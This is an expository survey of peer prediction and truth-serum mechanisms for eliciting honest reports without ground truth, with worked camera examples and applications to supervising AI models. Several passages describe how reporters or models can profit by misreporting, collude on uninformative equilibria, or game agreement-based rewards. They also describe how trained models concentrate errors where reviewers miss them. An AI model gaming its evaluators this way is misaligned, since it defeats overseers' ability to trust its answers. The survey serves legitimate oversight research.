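# Truth-eliciting mechanisms for AI models that do not share a prior

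## Rewarding honest answers that nobody can check

A truth-eliciting mechanism is a rule for paying or scoring several people or AI models based on their reports, meant to make honesty each reporter's best strategy. It is used when the person asking cannot observe the true answer, so the designer compares each report with the others. Economists and computer scientists call this problem information elicitation without verification, and most of the work on it dates from 2004 or later. Many of these mechanisms have mathematical guarantees, but *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviewed more than 25 mechanisms and found that the evidence that they work on people is sparse and weak.

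The guarantees often assume, among other things, a common prior, meaning that all the reporters start from the same probabilities. This is hard to assume about shoppers, and at least as hard to assume about AI models that different companies have trained on different data.

### Questions without an answer key

An online shop asks a customer who has used her new digital camera for a few days whether it takes good pictures. *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (Witkowski and Parkes) uses this example because every buyer gets the same model but individual cameras vary a little, so one buyer's experience is evidence about the next buyer's without settling it. The shop has no way to look up the right answer. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives several reasons why this happens. There may be no objective fact, as with "quality", or only the owners may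 know it, as with how often a product breaks down. The outcome may also depend on the report, as when a member of an admissions committee can in effect veto a candidate and so can always make her own low rating come true. Or the outcome may arrive too late to motivate anyone now. The reviewer also has reasons to stay silent or shade the truth, since writing a review takes time, benefits only other people, and may annoy the seller.

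Lehmann firmly holds that when the truth will become known, the designer should use it to reward reports. A suitable payment that compares a report with the truth makes honesty the best choice whatever the other reporters do, whereas a payment that compares reports with one another turns reporting into a game in which the players can collude. In theory, even a small chance of a check is enough. For example, someone who wants honest opinions on whether ten studies will replicate needs only a chance that one of them will be repeated. Comparing reports with one another is for questions that have no chance of being checked, such as what a patient drank during a drug trial, what would have happened under a policy that a government did not adopt, or how likely a catastrophe is that would leave nobody to pay the reporters.

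A developer might ask several AI models to read test results and judge whether its next model is safe to release. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) classes such judgements as "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Supervisors can still score the answers, but they reward whatever convinces them, and a model trained on those scores ends up with its errors concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds that reasoning traces keep getting longer, and that once a task approaches expert difficulty, human evaluators may themselves need a model's help to find the mistakes.

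Some methods try to draw the truth out of a single model without any labels. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of these methods on data closer to real use, such as data where the political leaning of a statement stood out more to the model than its truth. None did reliably well. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) instead ask several models and score each answer by how much it helps predict the other models' answers, an approach borrowed from the product-review literature.

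### Signals, priors and posteriors

The private piece of information that the designer wants is the reporter's *signal*. For the buyer it is whether her camera took good pictures; for a model it might be the answer its own reasoning arrives at. The *prior* is a reporter's probabilities over the state of the world and everyone's signals before she sees her own. Here the state of the world could be whether this camera is a good design or a poor one. Once she has seen her signal, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior*, the same probabilities brought up to date. (What would count as the prior of a language model is a harder question.)

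The most important part of the posterior is the reporter's belief about a *peer*, another reporter whose report the designer will use to score hers. A buyer with blurry pictures has some reason to think that other buyers have them too. Peer-based mechanisms depend on that link, because if her experience gave her no evidence about theirs, comparing her report with a peer's could not show whether she was honest.

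### Scores that reward the true belief

The basic tool is the scoring rule, which comes from forecasting, where the outcome is eventually observed. Suppose a forecaster believes that it will rain with probability p and announces a probability y. A scoring rule sets her score for each combination of announcement and outcome. It is *proper* if announcing y = p gives her the highest expected score, and *strictly proper* if every other announcement gives her a lower one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back at least to 1952 and the term to 1968.

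The obvious rule does not have this property. Suppose she earns y if it rains and 1 − y if it stays dry. Her expected score is py + (1 − p)(1 − y) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)y. This is linear in y, so she does best by announcing 0 or 1. If she thinks rain has a 34% chance, her best announcement is 0.

The logarithmic rule pays ln y if it rains and ln(1 − y) if it does not. The expected score is

p ln y + (1 − p) ln(1 − y).

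The slope of the expected score in y is p/y − (1 − p)/(1 − y), which is positive when y is below p, zero at y = p, and negative when y is above p. The expected score is therefore highest only when the announcement y equals the true belief p. These scores are negative, but adding a constant or multiplying by a positive constant does not change the best announcement.

The quadratic rule pays 2y − y² if it rains and 1 − y² if it does not. The expected score is

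p(2y − y²) + (1 − p)(1 − y²) = (1 − p + p²) − (y − p)².

Only the last term depends on what she announces, so a false announcement lowers her expected score by the square of its distance from her belief. For example, announcing 0.5 when she believes 0.34 lowers it by 0.0256, compared with about 0.052 under the logarithmic rule.

Both rules need an outcome, such as rain, and the camera example has none. The designer has only the other reports, so it uses a peer's report in place of the outcome. This weakens what anyone can prove, because the buyer does well by predicting what a peer will *say*, which rewards honesty only if the peer is also honest. The usual guarantee is therefore a *truthful equilibrium*, in which honesty is each reporter's best choice provided that the others are honest.

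A mechanism can have a truthful equilibrium without giving anyone a reason to be honest. If everyone is paid a flat fee, honesty is a best choice, but so is every other way of answering. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) points out that a worker on a flat fee may find it easiest to tick (a) for every question, and if finding the true answer takes any effort, a purely self-interested reporter will not look for it. Designers therefore look for a *strict incentive*, under which honesty has a higher expected score than any other report.

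### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest way to use a peer's report is to give a reward when two reports match. Designers call this output agreement. The ESP game, a 2004 online game, used it to collect labels for more than a hundred million images. Two players saw the same picture and scored when they typed the same word.

Lehmann's example shows that paying players for matching answers cannot collect expert knowledge that a player doubts her partner shares. One player recognises a picture of a lynx as an Iberian lynx, but doubts that her partner will. Suppose she thinks he has a 10% chance of typing "Iberian lynx" and an 80% chance of typing "lynx". With one point for a match, she expects 0.1 points from the expert answer and 0.8 from the general one, so she types "lynx". The payment has the same flaw as the straight-line scoring rule, in that it pushes her all the way to whichever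 answer she thinks is more popular.

Waggoner and Chen work out exactly what such a game can extract. It has a strict equilibrium in which players answer according to their common knowledge, that is, what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Knowledge that isn't common in this sense can be lost, even when every player has it. In one of their examples, two players must name the value of a hidden variable, star or triangle, and earn a point if they match. There are three possible situations, with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The value is star in the first and triangle in the other two. Player A can tell only whether the first situation holds, and player B only whether the third does. Suppose B starts out honest. Whenever she is not in the third situation she says "star", which is then slightly the likelier value. When A sees that the first situation does not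 hold, he knows the value is triangle, but he gives a 58% chance to the second situation, in which B says "star". So he says "star" in every situation, and B then has no reason ever to say "triangle". As a result, both report star even in the third situation, where both are certain that the value is triangle.

Waggoner and Chen prove that improving on output agreement requires an assumption about how the reporters' information is structured. Without one, no mechanism for rewarding answers that nobody can check can guarantee a strict equilibrium that draws out more than common knowledge. In their proof, one reporter knows far more than the rest. Two of her signals call for different honest answers, but her peers behave identically in both cases, so the same report is best for her in both. They also show that practically every mechanism of this kind has a second, useless equilibrium in which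 everybody ignores their signals.

The majority-vote reward used in AI training closely resembles output agreement. A model answers the same question several times and earns a reward for each answer that matches its most common one. Rahman, Shen and colleagues found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) that this helped only models with extra mathematical training. One general-purpose model improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed as it converged on a single output that maximised agreement.

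Agreement can still be a usable training signal when errors are scattered. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared how majority-vote rewards and correct answer keys would change five models on mathematics problems. Over a large batch of problems, the two changes pointed in the same direction, within measurement error, because the mistakes differed from problem to problem and cancelled out. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the correct labels did not harm the direction either, but flipping the same share by one rule common to all the problems destroyed it. Wilson and colleagues therefore expect agreement to fail as a signal where errors are shared, as with widespread misconceptions. Errors in hard safety judgements seem more likely to be of this kind, since Bowkis and colleagues expect shared weights, data and training methods to make AI systems' errors more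 correlated than people's. Cancelling errors also would not help the player who knows her lynxes, because she has a reason to keep quiet.

### A running example

A small example from Witkowski and Parkes shows how the alternatives work. A camera has either a good design or a poor one, and the prior probability that the design is good is 0.7. A buyer's signal is high (she likes the pictures) or low. The probability of a high signal is 0.8 if the design is good and 0.1 if it is poor.

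Before anyone opens the box, the chance that a given buyer gets a high signal is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.56 + 0.03 = 0.59.

Suppose a buyer's signal is high. Of that 0.59, the good design contributes 0.56, so her probability that the design is good rises to 0.56/0.59, or 0.95. Her belief that a peer also has a high signal becomes

0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.76.

Suppose instead that it is low. Low signals have a total chance of 0.41, of which the good design contributes 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Her probability of a good design falls to 0.14/0.41, or 0.34, and her belief that a peer has a high signal becomes

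0.34 × 0.8 + 0.66 × 0.1 ≈ 0.34.

(That the two figures of 0.34 coincide is an accident of rounding.)

| What the buyer has seen | Belief that the design is good | Belief that a peer's signal is high |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| A high signal | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| A low signal | 0.34 | 0.34 |

With these numbers, paying for agreement would work, but only because of the prior. Buyers expect a peer's report to match their own experience, whether good or bad, so telling the truth gives them the best chance of a match. If the camera had a better reputation, with a prior of 0.95 on the good design, a buyer with a low signal would still believe with probability 0.67 that a peer's signal is high. She would then be more likely to match by reporting high. This incentive to misreport appears once the prior exceeds 6/7, about 0.86. Miller and colleagues describe the same problem on eBay,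 where a customer who has a bad experience with a seller of excellent reputation still expects the next customer to be happy.

### What the designer knows about the prior

A better payment would be based on how the buyer's belief changes, from 0.59 up to 0.76 or down to 0.34, because it changes in the right direction even when the popular answer is wrong. Whether a designer can use this change depends on who knows the prior, and there are three cases.

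In the first case, all reporters share a prior and the designer knows it, so the designer can calculate the buyer's forecast from her report. When she reports "low", the designer uses a proper scoring rule to score a forecast of 0.34 against a peer's report. This is the peer prediction method of Miller and colleagues.

In the second, the reporters share a prior that the designer does not know, so the designer can no longer translate "low" into a number. But because the prior is shared, the designer can ask the reporters to predict one another's answers as well as give their own, and use the predictions to make up for the missing prior. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum of 2004 is an example.

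In the third case, each reporter has a prior that only she knows and that may differ from everyone else's. Witkowski and Parkes note that a designer who knew each reporter's prior could still compute her forecasts and proceed as in the first case. Without knowing the prior, though, the designer can't infer a reporter's signal from her belief. A buyer who says she gives a peer a 0.34 chance of a high signal may have started with a 0.7 probability that the design was good, then received a low signal. She may equally have started at about 0.06 and received a high one. Models that learned from different datasets may well be in this position, and Qiu and colleagues call the assumption of a shared prior the biggest barrier to using peer prediction in practice.

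## Peer prediction when the mechanism knows the shared prior

In the method of Miller and colleagues, the buyer reports only "high" or "low", and the designer uses that report to forecast the peer's report. In the camera example, the designer forecasts a 0.76 chance that the peer reports "high" if the buyer reports "high", and a 0.34 chance if the buyer reports "low". The buyer's payment is the forecast's score against the peer's actual report.

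Under the logarithmic rule, the payments are as follows.

| The buyer reports | Peer reports high | Peer reports low |
|---|---|---|
| High | ln 0.764 = −0.27 | ln 0.236 = −1.45 |
| Low | ln 0.339 = −1.08 | ln 0.661 = −0.41 |

A buyer with a low signal believes her peer will report "high" with probability 0.34. Her expected score is −0.64 if she truthfully reports "low" and −1.05 if she reports "high". With a high signal, her expected score is −0.55 if she truthfully reports "high" and −0.92 if she reports "low".

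The method also works for the camera with an excellent reputation, where paying for agreement failed. Suppose everyone's prior on the good design is 0.95 and the mechanism designer knows it. The forecast probability that a buyer's peer says "high" is then 0.80 if the buyer reports "high" and 0.67 if she reports "low". A buyer with blurry pictures still thinks her peer will probably say "high", but she expects a payment of −0.64 from reporting "low" and −0.68 from reporting "high". The margin is thin, but the mechanism designer can widen it by scaling up all the payments by the same factor.

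Miller and colleagues use the same multiplication to pay for effort. In the original example, with a prior of 0.7, a buyer who never tests her camera does best by saying "high", which gives her an expected score of −0.75. If she tests it and reports honestly, her expected score is −0.58. Testing raises her expected score by about 0.17, so if she values the time and trouble at c, the designer has to multiply the payments by at least 6c.

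### The proof, and the two lines that use the prior

Under the known prior, g(j | s) is the probability that a peer has signal j when the buyer's own signal is s. The proof that honesty is a strict equilibrium has five steps.

1. Suppose that the peer is honest, so that her report is her signal.
2. A buyer who has seen s believes that the peer will report j with probability g(j | s). *This line uses the common prior: g has to be the buyer's own belief.*
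3. If the buyer reports a, the designer scores the forecast g(· | a). *This line uses the known prior: the designer has to be able to compute g.*
4. The scoring rule is strictly proper, so her expected score is highest only if the forecast g(· | a) equals her belief g(· | s).
5. Different signals lead to different beliefs about the peer, so the two are equal only if a = s.

The condition in the last step is called stochastic relevance. Miller and colleagues show that when each kind of product generates a different mix of signals, the condition fails only by numerical coincidence. It does fail if the peer signal used for scoring is independent of the reporter's own signal. In that case, according to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on economic theory research with language-model agents, giving the same answer every time does at least as well as honesty.

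Under the logarithmic rule, the expected loss from a lie is the sum over j of g(j | s) ln[g(j | s)/g(j | a)], which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true belief and the forecast that the lie produces. It is zero when the two coincide and positive otherwise. In the camera example, the loss is 0.41 after a low signal and 0.38 after a high one.

The buyer does not need to know any of this. She only has to trust that the designer's forecast is the one she would have made. Miller and colleagues note that she loses this trust if she knows something relevant that the designer does not use, and their example goes beyond priors. An economist on a grant panel who knows some computer science may have an idea of how the computer scientists will rate a proposal. If the panel asks only for her own opinion, she may adjust it towards theirs.

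### Equilibria in which nobody looks

The proof assumes that the peer is honest. If the peer instead says "high" whatever she has seen, the buyer earns −0.27 by saying "high" and −1.08 by saying "low", so the buyer says "high" too. Always saying "high" is therefore also an equilibrium, and it pays more than the −0.58 that honest buyers earn on average. So does always saying "low", which pays −0.41.

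In *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) point out that peer prediction has dishonest equilibria that often pay more than honesty. They also study reporters who all agree to swap the labels, saying "high" for low and "low" for high. When the designer does not know the prior, no mechanism can guarantee that honesty pays strictly more than such a swap. They consider swaps unnatural because they need extreme coordination. Always saying "high" needs much less coordination, and reporters can do it without testing the camera.

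### How far a buyer's prior can stray

The proof works only if lines 2 and 3 use the same g. This report's own calculation tests how far the buyer's prior can differ from the designer's before honest reporting stops being her best response. The designer's prior stays at 0.7 and the payments stay as in the table. The buyer still agrees with the designer about the signal chances (0.8 for a good design, 0.1 for a poor one) and still expects her peer to be honest.

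Let q be her belief that the peer will report high. Reporting "high" and reporting "low" have the same expected score when

−0.269q − 1.446(1 − q) = −1.082q − 0.414(1 − q),

which gives q = 0.56. Above that she reports "high" and below it "low", whatever she has seen. She is therefore honest if her belief is above 0.56 after a high signal and below 0.56 after a low one.

A belief of 0.56 about the peer corresponds to a probability of 0.656 that the design is good, or odds of 1.91 to 1. A low signal divides her odds on a good design by 4.5 (0.9/0.2), so she stays honest after one if her prior odds are below 1.91 × 4.5 = 8.6, a prior of 0.90. A high signal multiplies her odds by 8 (0.8/0.1), so she stays honest after one if her prior odds are above 1.91/8 = 0.24, a prior of 0.19. She is therefore honest after either signal for every prior between about 0.19 and 0.90.

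| Buyer's prior | Her signal | Her belief that the peer reports high | Expected score for "high" | Expected score for "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Low | 0.67 | −0.66 | −0.86 |
| 0.70 | Low | 0.34 | −1.05 | −0.64 |
| 0.70 | High | 0.76 | −0.55 | −0.92 |
| 0.10 | High | 0.43 | −0.94 | −0.70 |

The optimist in the top row has blurry pictures but reports "high", because she thinks she got a bad camera by chance and expects the next buyer's to be fine. The pessimist in the bottom row likes her pictures but reports "low". Each of them gives the same report after either signal, so the designer learns nothing from their reports.

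Little of the width of the range from 0.19 to 0.90 is due to the scoring rule. Simply paying for agreement keeps buyers honest for priors between 1/7 and 6/7 (0.14 and 0.86). With two possible reports, any payment scheme has a single break-even belief, and buyers stay honest when the prior odds are between one-eighth and 4.5 times the break-even odds, so the highest odds in the range are always 36 times the lowest. Knowing the prior lets the designer position this range to include it, but not widen the range.

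The width of the range of priors depends on how much a signal reveals. If a good design gave a high signal 60% of the time and a poor one 40%, the factor of 36 would shrink to 2.25. A designer with a prior of 0.5 would then get honest reports only from buyers whose priors lay between 0.40 and 0.60. Peer prediction is thus least tolerant of differing priors when each reporter has only weak evidence, which is presumably when a designer most wants several opinions.

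Misreporting can also spread to a buyer who has exactly the designer's prior of 0.7, if she suspects that her peers have other priors. Suppose she thinks that more than a third of them are optimists who always say "high". After a low signal, she then puts the chance that a peer reports "high" above 0.56, and she expects to do better by saying "high" herself.

### Paying for more tolerance

So far, buyers could gain only a better score by lying. *Robust Incentive-Compatible Feedback Payments*, by Jurca and Faltings, adds an outside gain, such as a gift from the manufacturer. The tolerance for differing priors can then almost vanish. In the paper's example, the designer's prior probability that the product is good is 0.80. A good product gives a high signal with probability 0.9, and a poor one does so with probability 0.2. Lying brings a buyer an extra 0.05, measured as a share of the product's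 price. The cheapest payments that still make honesty worthwhile are 0.083 when two reports are both high, 0.15 when both are low, and nothing otherwise. Under these payments, a buyer whose prior is 0.82 instead of 0.80 expects 0.082 from honestly reporting a low signal and 0.087 from lying.

The cheapest payments are fragile because minimising the budget leaves no slack for errors in the designer's prior. Jurca and Faltings therefore look for the cheapest payments that make honesty the best choice for every prior within a set distance of the designer's. On 2,000 randomly generated problems, tolerating priors up to 0.1 away from the designer's raised the average cost about tenfold, though they note that their constraints were stricter than necessary. A second version, which limits how far the buyer's beliefs about her peer may deviate, is quicker to compute, but its cost also rises steeply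 with the tolerance.

Larger payments make an outside gain matter less, so they can restore tolerance that the gain took away, but only up to the factor set by the signals, which happens to be 36 again in this example. Beyond that factor, no payment based on one-word reports can separate an optimist with a low signal from a pessimist with a high one.

Miller and colleagues suggest letting buyers state their priors too. Jurca and Faltings show how a buyer can exploit this if she states her prior after using the product. In their example, a buyer with a prior of 0.82 and a low signal claims a prior of 0.11 and a high signal, which leads to nearly the same posterior. The designer then computes payments from the false prior, and she expects to receive 0.176 instead of 0.088. Asking for the prior before she has the product would prevent this but add a step to every purchase.

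### Estimating the prior from past reports

Miller and colleagues propose that the designer estimate the prior from the site's own records. The designer sorts past products by the share of high ratings they received, say into nine types from 10% to 90%, and counts the products in each type. The counts give the prior over types, and each type's share of high ratings gives its probability of a high signal.

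The records contain reports, but the proof requires signals. If a third of past buyers always said "high", good cameras would show 87% high ratings instead of 80%, and poor ones 40% instead of 10%. To trust the records, the designer must assume that earlier buyers were honest, but the payments meant to make them honest already depended on the right prior. The designer could avoid this circularity by using reports collected in some other way, for instance from testers whose honesty is not in doubt.

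Jurca and Faltings expect buyers' private priors to differ only slightly from the designer's, because buyers read the published ratings. This is plausible for a camera with hundreds of reviews, if buyers trust the site, but less plausible for a new kind of question. Miller and colleagues give the example of a research funder that opens a programme on a topic with few past proposals, where the programme officer and each reviewer may start with quite different expectations.

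### Letting a language model make the forecast

Counting past reports doesn't work for free text, because almost no review occurs twice. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead gets the probabilities that the method needs from a language model. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. The mechanism puts one reviewer's report into the prompt and pays her the logarithm of the probability that the model then assigns to the peer's report. This is the method of Miller and colleagues with the language model in place of the known prior.

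A second version also puts a synopsis, such as the paper's abstract, into the prompt. A review that only repeats the abstract then earns nothing extra, because the model could have predicted just as well without the review. In both versions, another model first rewrites the reviews in a standard form so that reviewers don't earn a higher score for sharing a writing style.

The guarantee needs a strong assumption. For every signal, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of the peer's report and the model's forecast must be at most some number ε, and all the reviewers must know this. Lu and colleagues prove that, if the peer is honest and diligent, a lie can raise a reviewer's expected score by at most ε. The optimist with a prior of 0.95 is an example. After a low signal, the divergence between her belief of 0.67 and the designer's forecast of 0.34 is 0.22, and lying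 raises her expected score by 0.20.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews, and of 1,000 restaurants on Yelp. They spoiled some reviews by deleting every other sentence or by swapping in a review of a different paper or restaurant. The average score fell in every test, although the drop was not always clear on the short and varied Yelp reviews. They then replaced human reviews of the papers with ones written by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Human reviews scored highest on average and GPT-3.5's lowest.

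The individual scores are noisy. Replacing a human review with one by GPT-4 lowered the score by 2.9 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20.5. Lu and colleagues found that the differences were roughly normally distributed, which implies that the human review scored higher only about 56% of the time. With the abstract in the prompt, the figure rises to about 64%. They reply that a payment only needs to favour good reviews on average, which is right for a reviewer who cares about her expected earnings. This helps less when someone has two conflicting answers and wants to know which to believe. The experiment also used reviews that people had written years earlier for other reasons, so it shows that the scores can distinguish good reviews from bad ones, but not whether people would write better reviews to earn them.

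Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, turned the payment into a way of grading language models. Their score is the increase in the log-probability of a reference review once the predicting model has seen the candidate's review. The reference can be another reviewer's opinion and need not be an ideal answer. On student peer reviews that an instructor had graded, the version of the score that uses an abstract reached a rank correlation of 0.48 with the grades, against 0.54 for GPT-4o judging the reviews directly. But the direct judge was easier to fool. Unlike the prediction-based scores, its scores rose when Xu and colleagues padded reviews with meaningless sentences, and were higher for reviews invented from the abstract alone than for real ones.

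Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, tested the payment of Lu and colleagues on ten translation, summarising and reviewing tasks, with about thirty prompted behaviours for each, from careful work to deliberate distortion. On average, the payment separated good-faith from bad-faith work on all ten tasks. They also measured how often a pair of faithful answers scored higher than a pair with only one faithful answer. The rate was 0.64 to 0.74 on nine of the tasks, but on ICLR reviews it was 0.42, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

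Robertson and Koyejo's own alternative needs no probabilities. It asks a language model whether two answers seem to be about the same source, and counts how often the model is right on real and on shuffled pairs. This did better on most tasks, with 0.70 to 0.77 on the same nine and 0.54 on the reviews. They warn that an answer filled with source-specific detail, useful or not, might also score well, but they did not test for this.

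### Whose prior is it?

Lu and colleagues' theory assumes that reviewers share a prior and that the language model approximates it. In their experiment, the forecasts came from a chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, prompted to act as the paper's second reviewer. Its probabilities therefore depend on the writing in its training data, its later training as a chatbot, and the prompt. Lu and colleagues did not ask any reviewers what they expected their peers to write, so nobody knows how closely the model's probabilities matched reviewers' expectations.

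The contents of the prompt can change the ranking of reviewers. When Xu and colleagues gave the predicting model only the abstract, several large language models outscored the average human reviewer. When they added a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that the paper's own authors mention, the humans scored highest. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models had earned points in the first case by repeating what the authors had said, which human reviewers tend to leave out. The reviews were the same in both cases, but the designer had changed the background information against which their informativeness was measured.

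Changing the predicting model mattered less. Rankings from the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 had a correlation of 0.93. This suggests that the rankings don't depend much on model size, but two models from one family are a weak test of whether models from different developers would produce similar rankings.

Lu and colleagues expect better language models to give better forecasts, and models have improved a lot since Llama 2. A better model should come closer to the true distribution of reviews, which helps with line 3 of the proof. But line 2 concerns what the reporter believes. If her expectations are unusual, they are no closer to an accurate forecast than to a poor one, and possibly further from it.

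When the reporters are themselves AI models, the predicting model is likely to resemble some of them more than others. Robertson and Koyejo cite earlier findings that model evaluators can be biased when they share an architecture or training data with the models they evaluate. Similarly, Xu and colleagues note that if every reviewer submitted text from GPT-4o, their method might unfairly rank GPT-4o first, so they require reference reviews that contain original human work. Like the optimist with the blurry pictures, a model from another developer could then earn more by reporting what models similar to the predicting model would say than by reporting what it found. Qiu and colleagues spread this risk by taking the probabilities from several models instead of one.

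## Truth serums: a shared prior that the mechanism does not know

Truth serums use the buyers' predictions of one another's answers in place of the prior that the designer lacks, but the buyers still have to share a prior.

### Two questions and two scores

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed rewarding answers that turn out to be more common than the reporters collectively predicted. For the camera, the shop would ask each buyer two questions:

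1. Did your camera take good pictures?
2. What share of the other buyers will say that theirs did?

Each answer earns an information score, which is the same for everyone who gave that answer:

information score of answer k = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ).

Here x̄ₖ is the share of reporters who gave answer k, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of all reporters' predictions of that share (the exponential of the average logarithm). If 30% of buyers say "low" and the geometric mean of the predictions is 20%, everyone who said "low" earns ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41. If only 10% say "low" and the predictions are the same, they each earn ln(0.10/0.20) = −0.69.

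Each prediction earns a prediction score:

prediction score = Σₖ x̄ₖ ln(yₖ / x̄ₖ),

where yₖ is the share that this particular reporter predicted for answer k. The score is zero if the prediction is exactly right and negative otherwise. It is the logarithmic rule again, applied to the actual shares. A reporter's total is her information score plus α times her prediction score, where α is any positive number that the designer likes.

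### Why an honest answer looks surprisingly common

A buyer with blurry pictures has some evidence that blurry pictures are common. Buyers with sharp pictures don't have that evidence, so she expects them to underestimate how many people will say "low". She expects this even if she thinks "low" will be a minority answer, which is the case where paying for agreement failed.

For example, everyone's prior probability that the camera with the excellent reputation has the good design is 0.95. A buyer therefore predicts that 80% of the others will say "high" if her own signal is high, and that 67% will if it is low. With many honest buyers, the information scores depend on the true design as follows.

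| True design | Score for "high" | Score for "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Good (80% say high) | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| Poor (10% say high) | −1.91 | 1.04 |

After a low signal, a buyer still gives the good design a probability of 0.81, but her expected score is 0.10 for reporting "low" and −0.33 for reporting "high". After a high signal, she expects 0.03 for reporting "high" and −0.11 for reporting "low".

The general proof assumes that there are many reporters, that the others are honest, and that signals are independent given the state of the world.

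1. If the state of the world is ω, a share p(k | ω) of the reporters give answer k. A peer with signal j predicted the share p(k | j).
2. By Bayes' rule, p(k | ω)/p(k | j) = p(ω | j, k)/p(ω | j). The right-hand side is the factor by which that peer would change her probability of ω if she learned that one more reporter had signal k.
3. The information score of answer k is the logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the peers. It is therefore the average of ln p(ω | j, k) − ln p(ω | j).
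4. The second term does not depend on what the scored reporter says. The first is a logarithmic score for a forecast of the true state, based on the peer's signal j and the reported signal k.
5. The logarithmic rule is proper, so the reporter does best if this forecast equals her own belief given j and her true signal s. Reporting s achieves that. *This line uses the common prior: the forecast comes from the peers' probabilities, and it matches her belief only if she started from the same ones.*

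The serum in effect scores each answer as a forecast of a state that the designer never observes. *Honesty via Choice-Matching* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) notes that, as a useful by-product, the scores also rank reporters by how much probability they give to the true state.

The proof also needs all peers with signal j to make the same prediction, a condition known as impersonal updating. For the incentive to be strict, it needs stochastic relevance too, as in peer prediction.

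The need for many reporters is a practical problem. In a small group, a reporter's own answer shifts the shares, and an answer that nobody gives has a share of zero, which has no logarithm. In Lehmann's example, a reviewer predicts that 1 in 16 of her colleagues will recommend a paper. The designer needs at least 16 answers before that prediction can be exactly right.

### When the others started somewhere else

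Suppose that a reporter's true answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. She expects 30% of the reporters to say yes, but she knows that the others predict 50%. If she is right about the 30%, the information scores are

ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.51 for yes, and ln(0.7/0.5) = +0.34 for no.

She gains 0.85 by lying.

Her reasoning is sound. She may have started by expecting 20% and moved up to 30% because her own answer was yes, which is the kind of change the serum is supposed to reward. If the others had also started at 20% and predicted about that, yes would have scored ln(0.3/0.2) = +0.41 and no would have scored ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13. But they started higher, so their predictions look to her like a large overestimate of yes.

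She still has the same incentive to predict honestly, because the prediction score depends only on how close her forecast is to the actual shares. The designer therefore receives "no" and a prediction of 30% yes, which looks exactly like an honest report from someone whose answer is no.

### The Robust Bayesian Truth Serum

Witkowski and Parkes's Robust Bayesian Truth Serum works with as few as three reporters instead of requiring a crowd, but only for questions with two possible answers. Three of the buyers, Ann, Ben and Cal, each give an answer and a forecast of the chance that another buyer says "high". The designer scores Ann as follows.

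1. Take Ben's forecast, y.
2. Let δ be the smaller of y and 1 − y. This is the furthest that the forecast can move in both directions and remain a probability.
3. Form a "shadow" belief for Ann, which is y + δ if she says "high" and y − δ if she says "low".
4. Score the shadow belief against Cal's answer with the quadratic rule.
5. Add a quadratic score for Ann's own forecast, also against Cal's answer.

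Under the quadratic rule, Ann's expected score falls by the square of the distance between the forecast and her belief. The two possible shadow beliefs are equally far from Ben's forecast, y, so she prefers the higher one if her belief about Cal is above y and the lower one if it is below. Honesty is therefore best whichever signal she receives only if y falls between the two beliefs she could hold.

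The common prior guarantees that it does. Ben bases his forecast on the prior and his own signal. If Ann knew his signal, she would base her belief on the same prior and both signals. A high signal of her own would put her belief above Ben's forecast, and a low one would put it below. She does not know his signal, but she does not need to, because honesty is best whichever signal he had. The original camera example, with a prior of 0.7, gives these numbers.

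| Ben's signal | Ben's forecast | Ann's belief if her signal is low | Ann's belief if her signal is high | Shadow for "low" | Shadow for "high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Low | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.68 |

Now suppose Ann is an optimist with a prior of 0.95, while Ben's prior is still 0.7. Her pictures are blurry. If Ben's signal was high, she gives a probability of 0.78 that Cal will say "high", and Ben gives 0.76. If Ben's signal was low, she gives 0.44 and he gives 0.34. Her probability is higher than his in both cases, so she says "high".

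Radanovic and Faltings designed a similar serum in 2013 for questions with more than two answers. According to Cvitanić and colleagues, it needs the additional assumption that the people who hold an answer expect it to be more common than anyone else does.

### Choice-matching

Cvitanić and colleagues wanted a rule that people could understand. They ask the same two questions, but the designer pays a reporter partly for her own prediction and partly for the predictions of the people who gave the same answer:

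payment = λS + (1 − λ)S̄.

S is the score of her own prediction under a proper scoring rule, S̄ is the average score of the other reporters who chose her answer, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. A buyer who says "low" thus ties part of her reward to the predictions of the others who said "low". If she thinks that they predict as she does, she wants her reward to depend on their predictions.

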